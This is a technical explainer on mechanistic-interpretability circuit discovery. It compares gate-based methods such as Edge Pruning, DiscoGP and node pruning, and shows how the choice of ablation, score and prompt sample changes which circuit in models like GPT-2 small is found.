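The final circuit can contain only whole edges, so gates must not stay half-open. Most methods prevent this by adding noise. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, use a formula from earlier work on compressing networks, known as the hard concrete distribution:

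*s* = σ( ( log( *r* / (1 − *r*) ) + θ ) / β )

*i* = min( 1, max( 0, 1.2 · *s* − 0.1 ) )

θ is the trainable number, *r* is a random number between 0 and 1 that changes at every step, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how sharply the gate switches. The second line stretches *s* to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so the gate is often exactly 0 or 1. With β = 2/3 and θ = 0, the gate is fully closed in 17% of draws, fully open in another 17% and somewhere between in the rest. With θ = 4, it is fully open in 92%. A gate in the middle range fluctuates from step to step and disturbs the output, so training tends to push θ far enough up or down that the noise has little effect.

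The loss, the quantity that training lowers, has two parts:

loss = faithfulness term + λ · sum over edges of P(*i* > 0)

The faithfulness term can be the KL divergence, and the second term penalises the circuit's size. The number of open gates has no gradient, so the penalty uses the probability that each gate is at least partly open, which is σ(θ + 2.4β). A larger penalty weight λ gives a smaller circuit. After training, the experimenter removes the noise and rounds every gate to 0 or 1.

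### One gate through one update

Suppose β is 2/3, λ is 0.5, and one edge has θ = 0. The random draw is *r* = 0.6, which gives *s* = 0.65 and *i* = 0.68. The edge therefore passes 68% of its current signal and 32% of the corrupted one.

In the backward pass, the gradient shows that opening this gate slightly further would lower the KL divergence by 0.5 per unit of *i*. At this point *i* rises by 0.41 per unit of θ, so with a step size of 1 the faithfulness term raises θ by 0.5 × 0.41 = 0.21. The size penalty lowers it by 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.07, where 0.14 is the slope of P(*i* > 0). Together they raise θ to 0.14, and the probability that the gate is at least partly open goes from 83% to 85%.

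If opening the gate lowered the divergence at a rate of only 0.05, the upward pull would be 0.02. The size penalty would be larger, so θ would fall to −0.05. Over thousands of steps, such small changes open some gates and close most others. Each step updates all the gates, and the pull on each one depends on how far the others are open.

### Subnetwork probing, Edge Pruning and DiscoGP

Cao and colleagues developed subnetwork probing to find out what the language model BERT had learned about grammar, not to find circuits of edges. The standard method, a probe, trains a small classifier on the model's internal vectors, but the classifier may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model has learned. Subnetwork probing instead masks the model's weights, singly or in groups such as all the weights of a neuron, and sets the removed weights to zero. It still trains a small output layer,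 and its loss rewards correct labels, whether or not the original model would have produced them. Conmy and colleagues later used a version of it as a baseline for ACDC.

Bhaskar and colleagues' method, Edge Pruning, moves the mask to the edges and replaces removed signals with those from the corrupted prompt. This takes a lot of memory. All components in a layer of an ordinary transformer read the same running sum, but gating each edge separately gives each component its own weighted sum of earlier outputs, so the program has to store those outputs separately. Bhaskar and colleagues also found that gates on edges alone did not make the circuits small enough, so they added a gate for each component that can shut off all its outgoing edges at once. They set a target size and let the penalty adjust during training instead of fixing λ. This gives researchers fairly direct control over the number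 of edges, which ACDC's threshold does not.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, introduced DiscoGP, which masks weights and edges together. It uses a Gumbel-sigmoid gate:

*s* = σ( ( θ − log( log *r*₁ / log *r*₂ ) ) / τ ), and *i* = 1 if *s* > 0.5, otherwise 0

The two random numbers *r*₁ and *r*₂ produce noise with the same distribution as in the hard concrete gate, and τ corresponds to β. Unlike the hard concrete gate, this gate is always fully open or fully closed when the network runs. Only the backward pass uses the smooth value *s*, so that θ still gets a gradient.

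| Method | What the mask covers | What replaces a removed part | What the loss rewards, besides small size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing | weights, singly or in groups | zero | correct labels |
| Edge Pruning | edges, with extra gates on components | the signal from the corrupted prompt | low KL divergence from the network's predictions |
| DiscoGP | weights and edges | zero | the network's own answers, and chance-level answers from the complement |

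### Fewer edges at equal faithfulness

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on four tasks in GPT-2 small. The clearest difference came on a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, where they searched on 200 prompts and tested on 36,084 others. An Edge Pruning circuit with 1.2% of the edges (roughly 390) was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 3.2% (roughly 1,040). The methods performed similarly on IOI with a single template and on choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, except in very small circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that testing single edges, or approximating their effects, works well enough on tasks this simple.

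They also varied the number of prompts, with all methods keeping about 3.4% of the edges. With 200 prompts, Edge Pruning reached a KL divergence of 0.25 in 46 minutes, ACDC reached 0.92 in 5.2 hours, and EAP reached 3.47 in 21 seconds. With 100,000 prompts, Edge Pruning reached 0.20 in 51 minutes, while EAP took 3.4 hours and did not improve. ACDC would have taken too long to run.

Comparing circuits by KL divergence favours Edge Pruning, because Edge Pruning trains on that measure and EAP cannot use it to rank edges. But Edge Pruning's circuits also had higher logit differences than the other methods' circuits on the tasks where Bhaskar and colleagues used that measure, and agreed more often with the network's answers on IOI. The comparison does not include EAP-IG, which can use KL divergence. All the tests used the same type of ablation as the search, so they show that the circuits carry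 over to new prompts but not that they would carry over to a different type of ablation.

Two further experiments used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so the correct edges were known in advance. Edge Pruning, here with zero ablation, recovered every edge and added none in a two-layer network that computes the proportion of x's in a sequence and in a three-layer network that reverses a list. In the three-layer network, it was easy to penalise circuit size too much or too little until Bhaskar and colleagues lengthened the training. A poorly chosen penalty would be harder to recognise in a network whose circuit is unknown. Compiled networks are also tiny and much tidier than trained ones.

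The largest test used CodeLlama-13B, which is more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 small and has 3.87 million edges in its graph. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". Bhaskar and colleagues searched for one circuit with prompts that gave an instruction and another with prompts that gave three solved examples.

| | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
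|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Example circuit | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

The shared edges alone score well above chance, which suggests that the model uses much the same mechanism in both settings. Accuracy slightly overstates how closely the circuits match the model. On its own type of prompt, each circuit gave the model's answer only about 90% of the time, and some of its correct answers were ones the model had got wrong. The search needed 32 high-end graphics processors for about 35 hours per circuit, and a circuit of 1,000 edges is still hard to interpret. Bhaskar and colleagues proposed a role for only two connected heads, which seem to link each operand to the operation before it.

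### Circuits that work with everything else at zero

Edge Pruning replaces the signals on the edges it removes with corrupted ones. Yu and colleagues think this makes the test of a circuit too easy, since the corrupted signals can still carry information that the circuit should supply. They require the circuit to do the task with everything else set to zero. In the 2025 version of their paper, *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, they call such a self-contained set of weights and edges a sheaf, to distinguish it from circuits tested by patching.

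Their loss has three parts:

loss = *L*(fidelity) + λ₁ · *L*(completeness) + λ₂ · *L*(size)

The fidelity term is low when the sheaf gives a high probability to the answer the intact network chose. The completeness term is computed with the mask reversed, so that only the rest of the network runs, and is lowest when the rest gives the possible answers equal probability. The size term is the average probability that a gate is open, calculated separately for weights and edges. Yu and colleagues avoid KL divergence over the whole vocabulary because it penalises a circuit for losing abilities unrelated to the task.

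To support their objection to patching, they compared the signals on each edge for clean and altered prompts using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. On IOI, the average similarity was 0.996 for signals from the corrupted prompt and 0.943 for mean signals, but only 0.597 for signals from an unrelated sentence. They concluded that an edge removed by patching may still carry much of the information the task needs.

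The measurement doesn't support a claim this strong. Clean and corrupted prompts are designed to be almost identical, so most of what their signals encode should be the same, but the small difference can determine the answer. Replacing the outputs of only four S-Inhibition Heads with their corrupted versions reversed GPT-2 small's preference between the two names. The objection does hold for the information common to both prompts, which patching leaves in place.

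The 2024 version gives these test accuracies for GPT-2 small, with ACDC's threshold set so that both methods keep a similar share of the edges:

| Task | DiscoGP: accuracy (edges kept) | ACDC: accuracy (edges kept) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | 98.0% (3.0%) | 85.2% (3.0%) | 50% |
| IOI | 100% (2.0%) | 51.6% (2.5%) | 50% |
| Factual questions | 98.5% (2.1%) | 0.1% (2.6%) | near 0% |

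DiscoGP also kept only 2–3% of the weights. A version that masked only edges still scored 95.5%, 100% and 96.6%, so masking weights was not essential to its lead. ACDC was probably at a disadvantage. Yu and colleagues describe it as a patching method, and such a search has no reason to keep edges that matter only under zero ablation. Removing ACDC's IOI circuit from the network also reduced accuracy to chance, at 50.6%. Its edges were therefore necessary for the task but not sufficient, which fits Yu and colleagues' distinction between the most important edges and a self-contained mechanism.

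The result on factual questions looks weaker in the 2025 version. DiscoGP's accuracy averages 93.1% over 12 kinds of fact, such as capitals and native languages, on the prompts used for training. Averaging the separate test results gives about 78%. When the question was which country or region a city is the capital of, accuracy fell from 94.6% in training to 57.7% on new prompts. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to facts being more dispersed in the network than grammar. A mask trained on some facts may therefore overfit to those prompts and drop the weights that store other facts. ACDC scored only around 1% on both the training and test prompts.

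### From edges back to nodes

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, December 2025) returns to masking nodes, but at several levels of detail at once. Its gates cover whole attention and MLP blocks, single heads and single neurons. Closing a block's gate also removes everything inside the block. GPT-2 small needs about 55,000 gates. Because the gates are on nodes, the program does not have to store a separate blend of signals for every component.

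Removed nodes take their values from the corrupted prompt. The loss combines KL divergence and a size penalty with a third term, which rewards the right answer until its logit leads the wrong one by a set margin. A later version of the paper, *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, compares the method with Edge Pruning and DiscoGP. These are its IOI results:

| Method | Heads removed | MLPs removed | Edges removed | KL divergence | Logit difference | Accuracy |
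|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning | 43% | 0% | 94.8% | 0.17 | 3.6 | 95.2% |
| DiscoGP | 59% | 0% | 98.5% | 6.69 | 8.8 | 93.1% |
| Node pruning | 76% | 50% | 93.7% | 0.47 | 5.0 | 95.8% |

Node pruning removed many more components than Edge Pruning but slightly fewer edges, though Haider and colleagues counted every possible edge between the remaining nodes as kept. Node pruning took 6 minutes and 6 GB of memory, against 46 minutes and 33 GB for Edge Pruning. Haider and colleagues also ran it on Llama-3.1-8B using a single 40 GB GPU. The method finds the necessary components but does not show which of them exchange information.

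Haider and colleagues measured a divergence of 6.69 for DiscoGP, while Yu and colleagues reported 0.02 for IOI. The figures probably differ mainly because Yu and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the possible answers, while Haider and colleagues compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary. DiscoGP's loss does not penalise changes in the probabilities of other tokens.

Haider and colleagues also reverse Yu and colleagues' argument about ablation, worrying that zeros and means put the network in an unfamiliar state, where training a mask may create a new solution instead of finding the one the network normally uses. Cao and colleagues' control experiment shows that masks can do this to some extent. They trained masks on a BERT whose layers had been reset to random weights. With the best masks, accuracy at identifying parts of speech was still 87.5%, compared with 93.4% for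 the trained model. Part of that accuracy came from the word vectors, which had not been reset, and from the trained output layer. When the word vectors were reset too, accuracy was 71.5%. On parsing sentences, which depends more on context, the score fell from 86.9% to 54.3% when only the layers were reset. Neither group tested whether corrupted signals prevent such new solutions.

### What joint training finds, and what it allows

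Joint training can find combinations that single-edge tests miss. In the earlier example with the score min(*a* + *b*, 1), ablating each edge separately leads to keeping neither. When training lowers both gates together, the score starts to fall as soon as *a* + *b* drops below 1, which discourages closing both. With a small size penalty, keeping one edge gives a lower loss than keeping two, so the search keeps just one, and which one is a matter of chance. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete. DiscoGP's completeness term can correct this by raising the loss when the omitted edge lets the complement do the task. With enough weight on this term, the best solution is to keep both edges.

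Joint training can also remove two edges whose effects cancel out, whereas ACDC may keep them. Gradient descent can close both gates together because the output changes little while they stay about equally open.

Training the gates together also makes the faithfulness score easier to exploit. EAP ranks edges by their estimated effect in the intact network, whereas a trained mask keeps an edge if it helps the circuit under the chosen ablation, even if the edge does nothing in the intact network. In GPT-2 small, more than 32,000 gates can adapt to one another during training, often on only a few hundred prompts.

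Bhaskar and colleagues deleted each edge of a finished circuit twice, once from the circuit and once from the whole network. On all four tasks, edges that mattered to the network also mattered to the circuit. But deleting some edges had no effect on the network and a small, measurable effect on the circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the circuit may lack the backup components that make these edges dispensable in the network, and they advise checking any finding about a circuit in the full model. Training doesn't always select the same edges. In 12 runs from different random starting points, Edge Pruning found circuits of similar size and faithfulness whose overlap was mostly 50–70%. Chen and colleagues measured an overlap of only 18.5% between two DiscoGP circuits that both solved IOI perfectly.

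## How the ablation and the score decide which circuit is found

A search keeps the edges that score well under its chosen ablation, so changing the score or the ablation can change the circuit. ACDC left out the Negative Name Mover Heads when it used logit difference as its score, and Edge Pruning finds less consistent circuits when it trains on a task-specific loss. Miller and colleagues took circuits that people had already worked out by hand and, without changing them, varied how they were tested.

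### Six choices in every ablation experiment

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation experiment by six choices:

| Choice | Options | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | how small a part of the network the circuit can single out |
| Component type | nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | how many later computations each ablation disturbs |
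| Replacement value | zero, noise, a mean, or the value from another prompt | what information the ablated parts still supply |
| Token positions | all positions, or only those the circuit specifies | whether a head in the circuit can also help at other positions |
| Direction | corrupted values into a clean run, or clean values into a corrupted run | whether the ablation removes the behaviour or restores it |
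| Set | the circuit or its complement | which part of the network is left to do the task |

The ablations described so far disrupt a clean run, but a circuit can also be tested by restoring clean values in a run on a corrupted prompt. Restoring them in the circuit should bring the behaviour back, while restoring them only in the rest of the model should not.

Corrupting the complement and restoring the circuit both test whether the circuit is enough for the task, but corrupting the complement is stricter. It confines the clean signal to the circuit, whereas after the circuit's clean values are restored, the signal can also travel through edges outside it. Ablating whole paths would be more precise, but it is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

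Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, including those of Wang and colleagues and Conmy and colleagues, and found that no two had made all six choices the same way.

### The same circuit under different tests

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of connections (edges) between heads at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating nodes. Their 87% therefore comes from a network that keeps every edge between the circuit's heads, including edges outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the circuit, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole network does. They found this worrying because ablating edges at specific positions is the test that best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis.

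Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, instead of respecting the positions in the circuit, also lowered the score.

BABA prompts scored consistently higher than ABBA prompts, so the result depends on the mix of the two. The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per sentence template, and an average over so few probably still contains traces of particular names, which push the network towards those names instead of just removing information.

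Even with the method fixed, the circuit matched the network on average but not on many individual prompts. The range covering the middle half of the prompts was up to 50 percentage points wide, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Such extreme values come from dividing by a small number, which also explains why the order of averaging, mentioned earlier, matters so much. Suppose the network has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1:

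- Ratio of means: (3 + 1) / (4 + 0.5) = 89%
- Mean of ratios: (3/4 + 1/0.5) / 2 = (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%

The ratio of means is also an average of 75% and 200%, but it weights each prompt by the network's logit difference, so the first prompt counts eight times as much as the second. The mean of ratios counts them equally. If the network's second logit difference were 0.01 instead of 0.5, the circuit would score 10,000% on that prompt. The mean of ratios would then be about 5,000%, while the ratio of means would be close to 100%. The ratio of means is more stable, but errors can cancel out in it, so Miller and colleagues recommend looking at the worst cases as well as the average.

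They found similar problems in two other circuits. One is the Docstring circuit, found in a four-layer transformer without MLPs that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. Heimersheim and Janiak, who discovered the circuit, had tested it by resample-ablating nodes at all positions. Under edge ablation, it scored much higher with mean values than with resampled ones. Scores fell sharply when the test restricted the circuit to the positions in its description, which suggests that important computation happens at other positions. A different test could have made Heimersheim and Janiak much more or much less confident in their circuit.

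The Sports Players circuit helps Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the whole model gives about 33% accuracy, the rate for guessing among three sports. Resample-ablating it gives 0%, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and the inserted values point to that sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation, but much higher under mean ablation. These results do not refute the original study, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found the full circuit.

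### Why the prompts alone do not determine a circuit

A circuit that fails one test and passes another might simply be a poor circuit. To rule this out, Miller and colleagues used the two Tracr networks mentioned earlier, whose algorithms are known. In the network that computes the proportion of x's, an edge runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer, which uses only each token's position from that edge.

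Token positions are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts. Under resample ablation, the corrupted prompt therefore supplies the right positions, and the circuit works without the edge that carries them. Zero ablation erases the positions, so the circuit needs that edge. The smallest working circuit therefore depends on the ablation, even when the prompts, network and algorithm are the same. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until one also specifies the ablation and the score.

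This affected an earlier evaluation by Conmy and colleagues, who searched with resample ablation but used reference circuits containing the edges needed under zero ablation. ACDC and two other methods therefore appeared to miss edges. When Miller and colleagues used reference circuits based on resample ablation, all three methods recovered both circuits perfectly. For the other two methods, they had also switched from ablating nodes to ablating edges, so the new reference circuits may not account for all of the improvement. ACDC already ablated edges, so its result is clearer evidence that the reference circuits mattered.

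By the same reasoning, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for IOI if the circuit should include the mechanism that determines that a name comes next, and mean ablation if it should only choose between the names. However, a mean over ordinary text, unlike one over IOI-like prompts, would also remove the information that a name comes next. The information that the ablation removes defines the task, so "zero" or "mean" alone does not specify the task.

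### Better and worse ablations for the same question

Some ablations are better than others. Each one removes information and puts something in its place. Which information to remove depends on the researcher's question, but the replacement can also cause damage, and some replacements cause more than others. In the Sports Players result, for example, if the aim is to remove the athlete's sport, inserting a different sport does more than remove it.

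In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. They either added random noise to the vectors of the key tokens or swapped those tokens for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". They then restored the clean values of single components to see which ones mattered. In GPT-2 XL, results from noise had suggested that factual recall is concentrated in MLPs around layer 16. The peak in the effect of restoring these MLPs was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement, where it barely stood out.

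Zhang and Nanda traced the effects of noise inside GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The Name Mover Heads normally give 58% of their attention to the right name. When the second "John" is replaced with "Mary", they attend to the other name in the same way, so the mechanism still works. Under noise, they split their attention between the names, with 26% on one and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads recovered the full logit difference after token replacement but only 49% of it after noise. Noise also made a head that helps with the task appear harmful. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative but recommend replacing tokens wherever suitable substitutes exist.

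They also recommend trying corruptions of different tokens. Patching detected one of the three Name Mover Heads when only the second "John" was changed. Changing the first "John" and "Mary" instead revealed all three with nearly every technique, because these heads copy those names. The two corruptions trace different information through the network, and neither is defective.

### How the score hides or reveals a component

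Zhang and Nanda advise against using the probability of the right answer as the score. A probability cannot fall below zero, so when it starts near zero, a component that lowers it has little measurable effect. With the second name changed, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. They counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, here a fall of about 0.027. One of the two Negative Name Mover Heads lowered the probability by 0.022 and was missed. When three unrelated names replaced the originals, the starting probability was only 0.0005, and both heads were missed. Logit difference detected both heads in both cases.

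This does not conflict with ACDC's failure to find these heads when guided by logit difference, because ACDC was maximising that score, whereas Zhang and Nanda look for large effects in either direction.

Logit difference also has the advantage of being unaffected by a head that raises the logits of all names equally, since such a head does not help to choose between them. Zhang and Nanda consider this the right behaviour for IOI. They consider KL divergence reasonable too, but such a head would affect it, so the choice of score also partly defines the task.

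### Optimal ablation

If part of the damage comes from the replacement itself, one can look for the replacement that does the least. This is the idea behind optimal ablation, which Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed in 2024. They replace a component's output with the constant

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average over prompts *x* of *L*( *M*(*x*) with the component set to *a*, *M*(*x*) )

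where *M*(*x*) is the intact network's prediction and *L* is a measure of mismatch, here KL divergence. No formula gives *a*\*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

Their case depends on distinguishing two kinds of damage, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, which makes the network treat the prompt as a different one or puts it in a state it never encountered in training. Suppose a network chooses between two labels using only one component. Without information from that component, a sensible network would give each label 50%, for a KL divergence of about 0.69, which measures what the component contributed. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from an input with the other label, the network gives the wrong label 100%, so the divergence is infinite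 and no longer measures that contribution.

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling from an unrelated prompt all insert a value that does not depend on the current prompt. None of them can do less damage on average than inserting the least damaging constant. Zeros and means are themselves constants, and a randomly drawn value does, on average, as much damage as the average of the constants it could be, which is at least as much as the least damaging one does. Since none of these values contains any information about the current prompt, Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond that of the least damaging constant to spoofing.

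In GPT-2 small, that additional damage was large. For the median head or MLP on IOI, optimal ablation caused 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation, but 89% as much as inserting values from a matched corrupted prompt. Matched prompts limit spoofing because they share most of their tokens with the clean prompt, but someone has to design them for each task.

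Optimal ablation is harder to use in a search because the best constants depend on which edges are in the circuit, so ACDC would have to refit them for every candidate. Li and Janson developed a method that avoids this by training the constants and the mask's gates together. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the KL divergence with optimal ablation was 32% lower than with matched corrupted prompts, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling.

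For any fixed circuit, constants chosen to minimise the divergence will give a divergence no higher than means do, provided that the fitting succeeds, so these reductions do not show that the circuits are better explanations. A comparison with the hand-found IOI circuit is more informative. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a divergence only 29% lower than the hand-found circuit's. Under the other methods, optimised circuits with fewer edges had divergences 84–85% lower. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the other methods had penalised a good circuit for spoofing. That inference assumes that the hand-found circuit contains the right edges, which is uncertain because the circuit failed Wang and colleagues' hardest completeness test.

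A fitted constant can also help the circuit do something it does not do in the intact network. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about whether the answer is "Mary" or "John", but it can change how other components behave. Suppose a head copies names only when a certain signal exceeds 2, and the signal never exceeds 1 in the intact network. Setting the signal to 3 would switch on a mechanism that the network never uses. Fitting could produce such effects in many ways, since even one constant vector for each head and MLP in GPT-2 small amounts to more than 18,000 adjustable numbers.

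Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms that the network did not previously use for the task. They think this unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. The backup heads in GPT-2 small weaken this argument, since they take over when other heads fail. Optimal ablation is therefore a good way to estimate how well a network could perform without a component, but a low divergence is weaker evidence that the network normally performs the task without it.

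Optimal ablation does not remove every mismatch between a circuit and the network. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) compares the two on prompts that the network gets right and on prompts that it gets wrong. An ACDC circuit for IOI gave the network's answer on 98.7% of the prompts the network got right, but on only 9.3% of those it got wrong. Optimal ablation improved both figures for some Docstring circuits, but large gaps remained on IOI. Choosing mean or resampled values according to the network's errors increased agreement on those errors, so the choice of replacement values explains part of the mismatch.

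### Drawing the graph more finely

Granularity can change which parts of a circuit appear necessary. Niels and Iván, two participants in a research training programme on AI safety, illustrate this with a network that adds the outputs of three components. Component A does the whole task. The other two always output −1 and +1, so they cancel out.

Suppose the graph represents the −1 and +1 components as a single node, O. Removing O changes nothing, so the circuit {A, O} is not minimal. If the graph represents them as separate nodes, zero-ablating just one leaves the sum off by 1 and makes the result wrong. Each component then passes the minimality test, so {A, −1, +1} counts as minimal, even though A alone does the task equally well.

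The finer graph hides unnecessary parts here because the test removes too little at a time, much as ACDC does when it keeps two edges that cancel out. Testing groups of components would solve the problem but would require many more tests. Resample ablation preserves constant outputs, so with it, removing −1 or +1 alone would do no harm, and neither would appear necessary. The minimality of a circuit therefore depends on both the graph and the ablation.

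### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have confirmed that scores depend on the ablation, and suggest when they depend on it most. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, ablates edges with values from the corrupted prompt. With mean ablation instead, Docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, but one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits that still scored well after a change of ablation usually contained most of the graph. This fits the explanation that the more edges an experiment overwrites, the more its result depends on the replacement values.

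*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports a contrasting case, in a model that learns from examples to give sums that are one too high. Ablating a set of heads made the model return to ordinary addition on every prompt, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to the prompt. This experiment overwrote the heads responsible and left the rest of the network running, whereas a faithfulness test overwrites nearly everything, so ablations that agree in the first kind of experiment may not agree in the second.

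The choice between nodes and edges also mattered in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC on a task that requires Pythia models to repeat a sequence of random words, then tested the edges shared by circuits from five sets of prompts. Keeping only those edges gave accuracies of 0.12 to 0.62, while keeping every outgoing edge of the components involved gave 0.51 to 0.99. The gap grew from 0.22 in the smallest model to 0.85 in the largest. On IOI, by contrast, the edge test had given the higher score. The additional edges can carry signals that help or oppose the task, so neither test can be assumed to be stricter.

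Makou and colleagues also found that circuits discovered with resample ablation performed poorly when tested with zero ablation. In the models with at least 410 million parameters, accuracy fell to near chance. With mean ablation it fell less, to between 0.14 and 0.68. Some of these models' circuits had scored above 0.9 with resample ablation.

Researchers have not settled on a standard method of ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of models trained with most weights at zero, uses mean ablation, arguing that it produces much more complete circuits than activation patching. It also lists the usual objections that mean ablation can put a model in an unfamiliar state, affect performance unpredictably and remove variation that the model relies on. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation but repeats its main experiments with mean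 ablation. Repeating a test shows whether the result is robust to the choice of ablation, but agreement between the two does not prove that the circuit is right. Both methods can also rank circuits in the wrong order.

A better experimental design can sometimes make the results depend less on the replacement values. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks GPT-2 small's heads to find the backup heads for IOI. It measures success by the chance that a real backup head ranks above a non-backup head, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ablating heads one at a time gave 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with resampled values, 0.70 with noise and 0.75 with means. Measuring each head's effect while other heads were also ablated gave 0.94 to 0.97 across all four replacements. Backup heads do little until other heads are ablated, so single ablations mostly miss their contribution.

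## How the prompts used in the search shape the circuit

Even with the score and ablation fixed, searching with a different sample of prompts can lead to a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) therefore treats a circuit as an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. One can then ask how large the sample has to be, how much the circuit would change with another sample, and which kinds of prompt the sample leaves out.

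### How many prompts a guarantee would take

Probability theory limits how far a search can overfit to its sample. Hoeffding's inequality applies when a score lies between 0 and 1 on every prompt, as answer agreement does, and the circuit is chosen before anyone looks at the prompts. The probability that the circuit's average score on *n* independent prompts exceeds its true average by more than ε is then at most exp(−2*n*ε²). If ε is 0.05, or 5 percentage points, this probability is at most 5% with 600 prompts.

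A search, however, picks its circuit because it scores well on the sample, and among many candidates some will score well by luck. To cover all *N* candidates at once, one multiplies the probability by *N*:

*N* · exp(−2*n*ε²) ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ( ln *N* + ln 20 ) / ( 2ε² )

GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges, and there are about e^4461 ways to choose 1,000 of them. For circuits of that size, the formula gives (4461 + 3) / 0.005, or roughly 890,000 prompts. There are only about e^29 possible circuits of three edges, so 6,500 prompts are enough.

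These numbers are upper bounds that hold for any network and any search, and real gaps can be far smaller. Many circuits differ only in edges that barely affect the output, so their scores rise and fall together, but the formula counts each circuit as a separate chance of a lucky score. Edge Pruning's IOI circuits improved only slightly when the search used 100,000 prompts instead of 200, which suggests that 200 prompts had caused little overfitting. The formula does not apply directly to that comparison, because it used KL divergence, which has no upper limit.

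The guarantee covers only new prompts of the same kind. A search on 890,000 ABBA prompts could still return a circuit that fails on BABA prompts. The guarantee also applies only to the score, not to which edges the circuit contains.

### Edges whose effects vary from prompt to prompt

Most searches that score edges average each edge's effect over the prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured how much that effect varies between prompts by ablating every edge of GPT-2 small separately on each prompt, for the IOI and Greater-Than tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its average. When they used EAP's estimates instead of real ablations, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

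Averaging over more prompts reduces this noise, but edges near the cutoff can still change places. Suppose one edge has a true average effect of 0.100 and another 0.095, and each effect varies across prompts with a standard deviation equal to its average. Over 100 prompts, the error in each average is typically about 0.010, twice the difference between the edges. If the errors are independent, the weaker edge ranks higher in about 36% of samples. With 10,000 prompts this would almost never happen. When a circuit keeps a fixed number of edges, a swap across the cutoff changes the circuit even though the scores have hardly changed.

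### New samples, new wording and new settings

To see how much whole circuits change, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on many versions of the same dataset. They made 100 versions by bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts at random from the original set and allows repeats, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits:

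| Task | Model | Resampled | Newly generated | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
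| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |

Surprisingly, resampling changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did. Over the five rows with all three figures, the averages are 0.43 for resampled, 0.75 for newly generated and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B, the IOI circuits from resampled data gave a different answer from the model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for newly generated data. Repeating some prompts and dropping others seems unlikely to cause this much disagreement, so the datasets may have differed in other ways.

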